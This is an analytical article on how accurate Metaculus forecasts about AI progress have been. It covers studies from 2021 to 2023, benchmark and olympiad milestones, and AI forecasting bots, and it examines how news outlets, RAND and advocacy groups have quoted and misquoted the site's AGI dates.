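Neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody can score its forecasts yet. But Metaculus users have forecast nearer events in AI, such as benchmark scores, contest results and company announcements, and many of those questions have resolved. Four studies scored these forecasts between 2021 and 2023. One concluded that they were close to random, and another that they were clearly useful.

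### The first count

The forecaster Charles Dillon published the earliest of these studies in July 2021, as a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities. He collected 259 AI questions, of which 64 had answers he could use. For each question he took the forecast made a quarter of the way through its life, because the answer is often obvious near the end.

Forty-one questions asked for a date, and seven of those had resolved. Six of the seven events had happened before the median date, and five of the six before the early quartile. A date question normally resolves only when the event happens, so in 2021 the resolved questions were mostly the ones where the event had come early. The seven results are therefore not strong evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress too slowly. To account for this, Dillon also counted the questions that were still open, and checked the probability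 forecasters had given to each event happening by then.

| Chance given that the event would already have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the lowest probability in each band, the forecasts in the top three rows imply an expected 5.75 events, and four had happened. With the open questions included, progress was if anything slower than forecast. The difference is small, though, and according to comments on one of the open questions, that question should perhaps have resolved already.

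The results of the yes-or-no questions were similar. Forty-one of them asked whether a development would occur by a deadline, typically within about 11 weeks. The median users' probabilities added up to 17.5 developments, and 11 occurred. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The true figure is higher because AI developments tend to occur together or not at all. When Dillon used the probabilities of the more cautious users (the 25th percentile), the figure rose to 25%. He called the evidence weak, which seems right.

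Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 questions that asked for a number, and slower on the other eight. More worryingly, only two of the 16 answers fell inside the forecasts' interquartile range, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly about once in 480 tries. The two answers inside the range were both for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic.

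The data were also incomplete because many AI questions were overdue for resolution. Their author told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so.

### The argument over "near chance"

In March 2023, Metaculus's track record page showed that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions in the "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. Because a forecast of 50% on every question earns 0.25, a critic who cited these scores wrote that the AI forecasts performed close to randomly.

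The critic also calculated a harder baseline. About 36.5% of the AI questions in the sample resolved as yes, and a forecaster who gave 36.5% for every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but people who write forecasting questions know that most questions resolve as no.

Metaculus replied that the critic had used only one of several categories that contain AI questions. Including the others gave 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and a score of 0.207. If the critic's sample had 46 of those 64 questions, the two scores imply that the other 18 averaged about 0.13, which is close to the site's usual score.

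The reply's second argument was that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get a Brier score of 0.207. When such a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p*, it happens a fraction *p* of the time. The expected Brier score is then *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.206 for 29% and 0.09 for 10%, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score near 0.25 if the questions are uncertain enough. Metaculus simulated outcomes on the assumption that the community's average forecast on each question was exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

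This is a good defence of the forecasters' calibration, but the critic's complaint was mostly about how little they knew. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The community's score was 17% better than always predicting 50% and 11% better than always predicting the critic's base rate. Metaculus users were very uncertain about yes-or-no questions on AI, and they seem to have known roughly how uncertain they were.

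The community's forecasts did better on questions with a date or number as the answer. Metaculus scored 88 of these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a whole probability curve. For a date question, CRPS scores the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each date in the range, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. The community averaged 0.096, which was 44% better than the 0.172 for a flat curve that treats every answer in the range as equally likely. Metaculus calculated a chance of less than one in a thousand that luck could account for the difference.

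A flat curve is easy to beat, however. On a question about next year's best score on some benchmark, it gives as much probability to a doubling as to no change, so a forecaster who looks up the current record and concentrates probability around it will easily do better. CRPS also penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic score Metaculus uses for its own users. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the reply, acknowledged in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst.

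The critic later looked at how the scores changed with forecast length. The table gives the community prediction's Brier score on yes-or-no questions, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.198 (46) | 0.092 (1,710) |
| 1 month | 0.205 (40) | 0.112 (1,463) |
| 6 months | 0.240 (21) | 0.127 (777) |
| 1 year | 0.254 (13) | 0.145 (334) |
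| 3 years | 0.292 (1) | 0.133 (57) |

A year ahead, the community scored 0.254 on AI questions, slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. But each row covers a different set of questions, since a forecast can be scored a year ahead only if the question was open that long, and this score comes from only 13 questions. If a forecaster correctly gave a 30% probability to each of 13 independent events, the expected score would be 0.21, but there would be about a one in six chance that six or more of the events would happen, making the score 0.275 or worse. The 0.254 is therefore weak evidence that the one-year forecasts were worthless, and no evidence that they were good.

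The published figures can therefore all be correct. The 0.237 and the 0.207 cover different questions, and both average over forecasts made at every stage while a question was open. The 0.254 covers only the earliest forecasts, which are the hardest. The CRPS result is for a different kind of question with an easier baseline.

### A tournament with prizes

These studies provide little evidence on whether forecasters expected too much or too little from particular kinds of progress. The best data on this come from a tournament that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, the aggregate weighted by track record, as it stood when each question closed. The answers came between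 four months and two years later.

The pooled forecasts showed no bias, but Prieto found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. The table counts the questions by where the answer fell on the forecast curve. "Close" means within two percentile points of the median.

| Type of question | Faster or higher than the median | Close | Slower or lower |
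|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Number of papers | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Computing power | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Economic indicators | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Several of the misses on computing and economics had little to do with AI. Users expected the best graphics card to offer about 69 points of performance per dollar in January 2022, and the actual figure was 23, because shortages and cryptocurrency mining had driven up prices. They also expected Alphabet to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, and after a year of falling share prices it was worth $1.05 trillion. Prieto doubted that some of these measures were relevant to AI progress at all. Many of the supercomputers in the official rankings, for instance, run physics simulations.

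The errors on benchmark questions are more informative. In early 2021 users forecast the best score that any system would reach that June on COCO, a test of recognising objects in pictures. Their median was 57.4, with an interquartile range from 57.3 to 57.6, and the actual best score was 58.7. The median was only about 2% too low, but users had expected almost no change from the existing record, so they failed to predict almost all of the improvement. Prieto noticed the same pattern on other questions. When a few months passed without news, users settled on the current record, and then somebody published a better result that was in line with the trend of several years.

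Some benchmark forecasts instead overestimated progress, usually because researchers had stopped working on the benchmark. Metaculus users expected the record score on Montezuma's Revenge, among programs without built-in knowledge of the game, to reach about 1.5 million points by February 2023. The question resolved at 43,791, the same figure as a year earlier.

The forecasts were mediocre by the site's standards. About 70% beat a flat curve, but the average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. They were much better calibrated than those in Dillon's sample, with 31 of the 69 answers falling inside the interquartile range. The longest forecasts were no less accurate than the shortest. This differs from the critic's table, though Prieto's analysis covered more questions, used a different aggregate and included no yes-or-no questions.

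### Single milestones since 2021

The community's clearest miss on an individual milestone was in programming. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) was about the informatics olympiad, the main programming contest for school students. It resolved to 3 February 2025, apparently because of an OpenAI paper published that day reporting that o3 had reached gold-medal level on the 2024 problems. On that date, the early quartile of the community's forecast was still almost a month away.

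The mathematics olympiad result was also a surprise, but a less clear-cut one. In early July 2025, the related questions listed on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) included a median forecast of January 2026 for a gold medal by a publicly available language model. On 19 July OpenAI announced a gold-level result under the same exam rules as the human contestants, which Willison (2025) called notable in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model was experimental and unreleased, so the result did not meet the requirement of public availability. It also did not resolve another Metaculus question about the olympiad, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which remained open.

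Two other benchmark questions show that a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on when it is read, and that a question can stay open if nobody runs the test. The median for Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) was almost exactly right when the question closed, but nearly all the results were in by then. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80%* (2021), which asks about first attempts at competition-level coding problems, was apparently still open in mid-2026 under a shorter title, although AI systems had been beating most human contestants for over a year. The table also includes the Montezuma's Revenge question from spring 2025.

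| Milestone | Median and when it was read | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the informatics olympiad | 28 November 2025 (last before resolution) | 3 February 2025 | 10 months too late |
| Maths olympiad gold by a public language model | 10 January 2026 (early July 2025) | Gold level by an unreleased model, 19 July 2025 | Probably too late |
| Maths olympiad gold by an open-source AI | July 2026 (October 2024) | Still open after July 2025, median then 15 August 2026 | Unsettled |
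| Best MATH score by 2025 | 95.0% (at closing) | 94.8% | Almost none |
| 80% of competition-level coding problems | 2027 (March 2025) | Open in June 2026, median then 27 October 2027 | Unsettled |
| Learning Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes | 29 January 2026 (spring 2025) | No known success | Too early |

The Turing test questions don't yet show how accurate the forecasts were, because Metaculus closed the one about the Loebner silver medal as ambiguous and the others are still open. Metaculus also had a question on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and it resolved as no.

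Dillon's problem with date questions applies to this table too. The informatics question was due to stay open until the end of 2079, so in 2025 it could resolve early but not late. A fairer check takes questions with a known early quartile that has now passed, whatever happened afterwards, and asks how many of the events occurred in time. Each forecast gave a 25% chance. There are five such questions here:

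- the informatics olympiad (by 1 March 2025), which happened;
- maths olympiad gold by an open-source AI (by March 2025), which did not;
- competition-level coding (by 2025), which did not;
- weakly general AI, as forecast around the end of 2024 (by 10 September 2025), which did not;
- general AI, as forecast in February 2025 (by 10 October 2026), which did not.

The forecasts implied a count of 1.25 out of five, and the actual count, one, is the closest possible whole number. Five questions with overlapping causes cannot prove much, but they show that the early olympiad results are compatible with sensible forecasts.

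Forecasts erred in both directions before and after 2022. In Dillon's data, which end in 2021, yes-or-no forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about AI, but benchmark forecasts were already too pessimistic in 2021. On the questions for June 2021 in Prieto's tournament, progress was faster than the median forecast seven times, close to it four times and never slower. On those for February 2023, after ChatGPT, it was faster six times and slower five times. In a separate 2021 contest on the site Hypermind, forecasters greatly underestimated MMLU scores a year ahead. Because of that miss, Metaculus asked its own users about later dates in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

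Whether forecasters expected too much or too little seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the year. They have tended to underestimate results on benchmarks and contests that leading laboratories were trying to win, and to expect too much when the answer depended on someone choosing to run an old test, publish a paper or submit an official entry. After 2022 the laboratories had far more money and attention to put into the benchmarks and contests they wanted to win, so the underestimates became larger and better known.

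### When AI would forecast better than people

Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* on 24 April 2021 (Metaculus, 2021). In March 2025, the median forecast from 172 users was 2031, with an interquartile range from 2026 to 2043. By October 2025, the median was January 2031. Eleven months later, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup.

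The Cup is a seasonal contest on the site, with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. People and bots compete on the same leaderboard. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a TIME report that a bot finished in the top ten in summer 2025. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and other accounts. By 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the final result as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

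Winning the Cup usually takes both skill and luck, because there are so few questions and more than a thousand human entrants. Bots can also research and update every question around the clock, which most human entrants cannot do because they have jobs. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compared the results to exhibition matches and said that they do not prove AI forecasters are as good as human ones. But he had changed his mind about AI forecasters since the previous year, when he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people.

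In a stricter comparison, Metaculus has ten paid professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
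| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Whether AI forecasts better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. By October 2025 the best models had passed the typical member of the public on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark. By May 2026 they were close to Metaculus's community prediction in accuracy. In September 2026 they beat everybody who entered the Cup. They have tied with a team of professionals but not yet beaten it.

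While the bot team was closing nearly all of the gap, the median forecast date slipped by 19 months, from January 2031 to August 2032, its last value before Metaculus annulled the question. The question was annulled by June 2026, so no result from the Cup or elsewhere will resolve it. Metaculus may have annulled it because "better than humans" can be read in several ways.

The median moved later as the event came closer, possibly because a few recent forecasts had a large effect on it. Only 13 new people forecast on the question after March 2025, and if all 185 forecasts were still in effect, the newest 17 or so had half the total weight. A handful of sceptics could therefore have moved the median by more than a year. Many of the other users had probably last looked at the question when bots were still easy to beat.

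Forecasts did better on questions with a more definite test. When Metaculus's forecast date for AI to be better than humans was August 2032, the site also gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat a team of professionals in some tournament before 2030. Users of *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?* pointed out in its key factors that one victory is enough, which makes the test easier but cannot account for the whole difference. Metaculus (2024) also asked when an AI would be among the best forecasters on the site. In July 2025, the question's 17 forecasters had a median of 11 February 2028 and an early quartile of 27 August 2026. If the Cup counts, an AI reached the milestone within weeks of the early quartile and about 17 months before the median.

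Forecasts outside Metaculus varied more. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), an update to ForecastBench, contrasted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. It reported that superforecasters were then modestly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026 the benchmark's organisers announced that superforecasters and the best model were statistically indistinguishable, so Cowen was right. Metaculus's median of January 2031 fell between his forecast and Silver's.

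On the most natural readings, the October 2025 median was about four years too late, out of a predicted wait of just over five years. The forecasters were less wrong than the median alone suggests, because their early quartile in March 2025 was 2026, so they had given a substantial chance to roughly what happened.

### From questions of months to forecasts of years

The median forecast for general AI is now more than three years away, down from about thirty years in 2020. Almost all the evidence on accuracy comes from much shorter forecasts. Dillon's yes-or-no questions had a typical horizon of 77 days, and the longest horizon in Prieto's tournament was two years. When the critic counted in 2023, only eight Metaculus questions on any subject had resolved after being open for at least five years. The community's forecasts on those questions, made five years ahead, had a Brier score of 0.278,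 which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Eight questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Skill at short forecasts also may not carry over to long ones. A forecaster can do well over four months by assuming that very little will change, as with the object-recognition benchmark, but a five-year forecast depends almost entirely on the rate of change. Someone who is 2% wrong about this summer's score may misjudge the time until a system reaches 90% by a factor of two.

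In October 2026, Todd compared recent forecasts of one to two years with what happened. The forecasts come mainly from a forecasting panel called LEAP and from surveys, not from Metaculus, but the pattern is similar to the one in Prieto's tournament. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel thought AI would be able to do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could by April. Yet forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

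Todd's explanation for part of the error applies to any benchmark. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expect the same gain in percentage points each year will underestimate progress for most of the climb. Todd had also thought the faster progress since 2024 might slow to the earlier trend, but it did not.

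Alexander calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects because methods that work on other subjects have underestimated its speed year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and according to Todd it seems to have solved one in September. Some of the researchers Alexander spoke to did not think forecasting AI posed a special problem. They may be right, because the outcomes of different AI questions share causes. A better training method raises scores on mathematics, programming and forecasting at once, so everybody who expected slower progress is wrong about all three.

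The samples are also less informative than their size suggests, because the outcomes share causes. If the outcomes of 64 questions have an average pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only as informative as that of 64 ÷ (1 + 63 × 0.1), or about nine, independent questions. At a correlation of 0.05, the equivalent is about fifteen. A single unexpected acceleration or lull in AI progress can therefore make good forecasters look biased or bad ones look accurate. The AGI medians depend on the same causes, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction as shorter-term forecasts made at the same time.

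The direction of any error in the AGI forecasts will depend on the question. If forecasters continue to underestimate what laboratories can do when they try, both AGI medians are too late. But the weakly general AI question also requires somebody to explore Montezuma's Revenge and document the SAT training data, and users have tended to predict milestones like those too early. Metaculus warned that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee a good forecast on any particular one, and that understanding factors such as access to hardware may be necessary but not sufficient for predicting when AGI will arrive.

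None of the 69 questions in Prieto's tournament was about robots. This is a further gap in the evidence on how to judge the general AI forecast, because having a robot assemble a model Ferrari may well be the last of the question's four tests to be passed.

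## How the dates have been quoted in media, policy and advocacy

Journalists, charities, academics, investors and campaigners have all quoted the Metaculus AGI dates, usually to argue that AGI could come sooner than most people assume. Many of the quotations contain mistakes, including a forecast of "50 years" in 2020 that appeared in a report for American policymakers.

### News reports and explainers

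In mid-2023 The Decoder, a news site about AI, ran the headline "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026". The headline used the forecast for weakly general AI, which was January 2026. Further down, the article explained both questions and gave the forecast for general AI as October 2031. A blogger who reposted the story on 18 July kept the 2026 date but left out the forecast for general AI, and said they were still in "the 2029 camp".

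The headline overstated the forecast. A system could pass Aguirre's four tests without being human-like in any other way, and a median of January 2026 means a later date was given even odds. January 2026 passed with the question still open. The Decoder also said that general AI would have to assemble a car, but the question requires only a 1:8 scale model.

Writers of explainers have generally been more careful. In February 2023 Our World in Data, a site that presents research in charts, gave a date of 2040 for general AI, as of November 2022. It cited this date alongside surveys of AI researchers to argue that public debate and major institutions had not caught up with the prospect of powerful AI. In a March 2023 forum post asking whether the new dates were a fire alarm, Leong linked to both questions and pointed out that the dates are for a public announcement, so a company could have a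 qualifying system earlier. The explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gave 2033 for general AI and 2027 for weakly general AI, both as of July 2025.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated on 26 June 2026, uses medians from Metaculus and Manifold to outline the coming years. In the introduction, AI Digest warns readers not to treat the specific months or years as definitive. Metta and colleagues also quoted the general AI median of 2032 in a May 2024 academic paper on how attackers could use AI to write malware.

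The careers charity 80,000 Hours cites the general AI forecast in a review of expert opinion. As of February 2026, the forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree.

### RAND's report

In April 2026 RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, published a review of AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues, with recommendations mainly for US policymakers. They reported that the Metaculus median had moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They treated this as one of several signs that forecasts of every kind had moved earlier, and advised agencies to prepare for a range of dates instead of waiting for experts to agree.

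They did not name the question, but the second date, 2033, shows which one they meant. In the first three months of 2026, the general AI median was between September 2032 and November 2033, while the weakly general AI median in March was April 2028. The 2033 figure is therefore correct for general AI, but the 2070 figure is probably about twenty years too late, since the medians for both questions seem to have started near 2050. If so, the median had moved earlier by about 17 years, not 37.

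The mistake seems to have started with ARK Invest's chart. 80,000 Hours then published a graph whose caption describes a fall from 50 years to five. Fifty years from 2020 would be 2070. Sarma and colleagues cite the 80,000 Hours review.

Language models drafted most of RAND's text. Each coauthor then checked every reference to catch invented or misquoted sources, which the team had found in earlier drafts. These checks might not have caught this mistake, because the cited review does contain the 50-year figure.

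The RAND report's summary repeats the claim that the forecast time to AGI fell from 50 years to five. Five years matched the forecast for general AI in February 2025, but by April 2026 the forecast was between six and seven years. An appendix gives the figure as "under ten years by 2025", which is correct but vague.

Sarma and colleagues add that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Passing the four tests in Metaculus's general AI question would not show that a system could do that. They also argue that sites like Metaculus probably give earlier dates than surveys because a narrow target is easier to reach. That reasoning fits the weakly general AI question better than the general AI question, which includes a robot test.

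They discuss Metaculus together with prediction markets, and also warn that long-running questions tie up bettors' money and that rich traders can manipulate thin markets. Neither weakness applies to Metaculus, because its users stake no money on these questions.

The report also leaves out that the Metaculus median for general AI, which combines hundreds of forecasts, moved 43 months later between February 2025 and January 2026. Sarma and colleagues do write that individual forecasters occasionally move their dates later, and a footnote names two who did so in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Andrej Karpathy. But readers who see only the 2020 and 2026 Metaculus figures would assume that the median had moved steadily earlier.

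In the same footnote, they argue that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 matters little in practice compared with the shift over five years. But elsewhere they warn that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. A three-year change in the forecast matters a great deal for a government programme that takes five years to set up.

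Correcting these points would not overturn their main conclusion, because the median did move earlier between 2020 and 2026. They rate the direction of the shift as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. The high rating depends partly on different forecasting methods being independent of each other, which is doubtful because Metaculus users can read the expert surveys, and the background text of Aguirre's question quotes two of them.

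### Mixed questions and missing dates

A summary box in The Decoder's 2023 article stated that the date for human-like AI had moved about 25 years earlier in one year. The box was describing the median for weakly general AI, which had moved almost 17 years earlier in that year, from October 2042 to January 2026, and about 24 years earlier since early 2020. The 25-year figure was about right for general AI, whose date had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031.

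Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* confuses the Metaculus questions more seriously. Its description gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 to 2045, a Metaculus median of November 2027, and a fall in the expected wait from 50 years to five. The November 2027 date comes from the weakly general AI question, probably from around the end of 2025, when the median for the general AI question was 2033. It is earlier than the range given in the same sentence, and it was about two years away at the time, not five.

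Combining the questions in this way greatly exaggerates the fall. Someone who compared 2070 with November 2027 would report a change of about 42 years, but between 2020 and late 2025 the weakly general AI median moved about 22 years earlier, and the general AI median about 17.

Other writers omit the date on which they read the median. Longterm Wiki summarises Ånestrand's review with a median of mid-2030 and a range from 2026 to 2039, but does not mention that these figures are from February 2025. By January 2026 the median was more than three years later, and by December 2026 it had moved back close to mid-2030.

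Partial updates cause similar problems. When 80,000 Hours added the February 2026 figures to its review, it noted that the forecast date had moved later over the past year. But the graph's caption still puts AGI five years away, and the summary table still lists the January 2025 forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The caption also mislabels the median forecast as a mean.

At least one mistake makes the fall look smaller. The main text of the Our World in Data article describes a drop of "about a decade" in spring 2022, but an endnote gives 2058 for March and 2040 for July, a difference of 18 years.

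### Missing ranges and supposed experts

Neither The Decoder nor RAND gave an interquartile range, though it would have helped RAND's argument. Sarma and colleagues warn that some credible forecasters, including heads of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave far less time to prepare. Without the range, a reader might take the Metaculus figure of 2033 as evidence against these shorter timelines.

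Metaculus users gave that possibility substantial weight. In June 2026 their median date for general AI was February 2033, with an interquartile range from March 2029 to June 2041. If the probability between March 2029 and the median was spread evenly, the forecast implied a little under a one-in-three chance of general AI by April 2030, four years after RAND published.

Several writers also describe Metaculus users as experts. The World Economic Forum reprinted the Our World in Data article under a new headline, *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). Roser told readers that the Metaculus forecasters were not experts in AI, but the Forum's summary described the chart as showing "the responses of experts". The original article included forecasts from 1,128 people, 315 of whom were Metaculus users.

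80,000 Hours lists Metaculus under "Expert forecasters", which is more defensible because it refers to skill at forecasting. But "Metaculus users" would be more accurate, since anyone can open an account and forecast on the AGI questions, and a newcomer's first forecast counts as much as one by a user with an excellent record.

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Samotsvety team used different definitions of AGI from Metaculus, although the same review lists all three as sharing one. The tournament replaced Metaculus's model car task with the game Montezuma's Revenge. Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Some of the difference between the groups' dates therefore comes from their definitions.

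### October 2025 and December 2026

Even a writer who makes none of these mistakes can give very different impressions by choosing which readings to compare. All the medians in this table are for general AI.

| Readings compared | Change | What a writer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| April 2030 (22 February 2025) and June 2033 (30 October 2025) | 38 months later | AGI is getting further away |
| June 2033 (30 October 2025) and 15 April 2030 (6 December 2026) | 38 months earlier | AGI is approaching fast |
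| 4 April 2030 (22 February 2025) and 15 April 2030 (6 December 2026) | 11 days later | Little has changed |
| mid-2057 (about the end of March 2022) and June 2033 (30 October 2025) | 24 years earlier | AGI is much closer than people thought |

In October 2025 the median date was more than seven and a half years away, and in December 2026 it was less than three and a half. For American officials, this difference changes which administration would have to deal with AGI. The October 2025 median falls after the next presidential term, which runs from January 2029 to January 2033, and the December 2026 median falls near the start of that term.

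The early quartile was 13 October 2028 in the October 2025 reading and 26 March 2028 in the one that Metaculus displayed in mid to late 2026. Both dates fall within the current president's term. The early quartile moved less than seven months between the readings, while the median moved 31 months. But the early quartile had moved more between February and October 2025, when it shifted later by two years.

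### Arguments over whether to use the median

In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review of AGI forecasts that gave Metaculus an explicit weight. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five judgement-based forecasts was to be well calibrated. Epoch then scaled the weights to add up to 1 and averaged them across the staff.

| Forecast | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 |
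| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 0.08 |

Cotra and Karnofsky were then both at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Individual Epoch staff gave Metaculus weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.40. Most of them knew the site and trusted its forecasting, though Epoch acknowledged that nobody knew how accurate Metaculus users were on long-term AI questions. Epoch called the weights a rough guide to how far its team trusted each source, so the weight of 0.23 does not mean a 23% chance that Metaculus was right.

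Epoch quoted Metaculus more fully than most. It used the general AI forecast of 11 October 2022, which had 314 forecasters and gave a median of 2039, a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2193.

Epoch combined the five forecasts by converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking a weighted geometric average, which gave a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Without Metaculus, and with the other weights scaled up, the result is about 55%. Metaculus's weight therefore mattered little, since its 63% was close to the 60% that both Samotsvety and Cotra gave. The two most trusted sources also overlap, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus.

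Critics give several reasons for ignoring the date. When Leong posted the new medians in 2023, Guy Raveh compared such forecasts to a coin toss. 80,000 Hours notes that the forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, though it still gives their forecasts some weight. Sarma and colleagues cite an older study which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The general AI median fitted that pattern in October 2022, when it was 17 years away, but by March 2023 it was about ten years away, and it has stayed below 15 since.

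Colbourn campaigns for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI because he thinks AGI could kill everyone. He prefers to set the deadline at the date when the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 10%, rather than at the median. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI that year at 10%. The Metaculus forecast of October 2025 implies nearly the same date. It gave a 25% chance of general AI by 13 October 2028, so if that probability was evenly spread, the chance reached 10% in early January 2027.

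For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, an early date like this is more useful than the median, for the same reason that people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But it is a risky slogan, because even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, nine out of ten such deadlines will pass without AGI. On the February 2025 curve, the same calculation puts the 10% date in October 2025. A campaign that announced that deadline would have had to explain why nothing happened and then set another one more than a year later.

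Early dates also suit people who want more money to go into AI. ARK Invest, which sells funds that hold technology shares, used its chart of the shrinking forecast time to AGI in a report for investors. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts can attract funding and talent and so speed up development. Such forecasts can also make regulation seem more urgent. A campaigner for a pause and a fund manager can therefore quote the same Metaculus median for opposite purposes, and both have a reason to choose the reading that puts AGI soonest.
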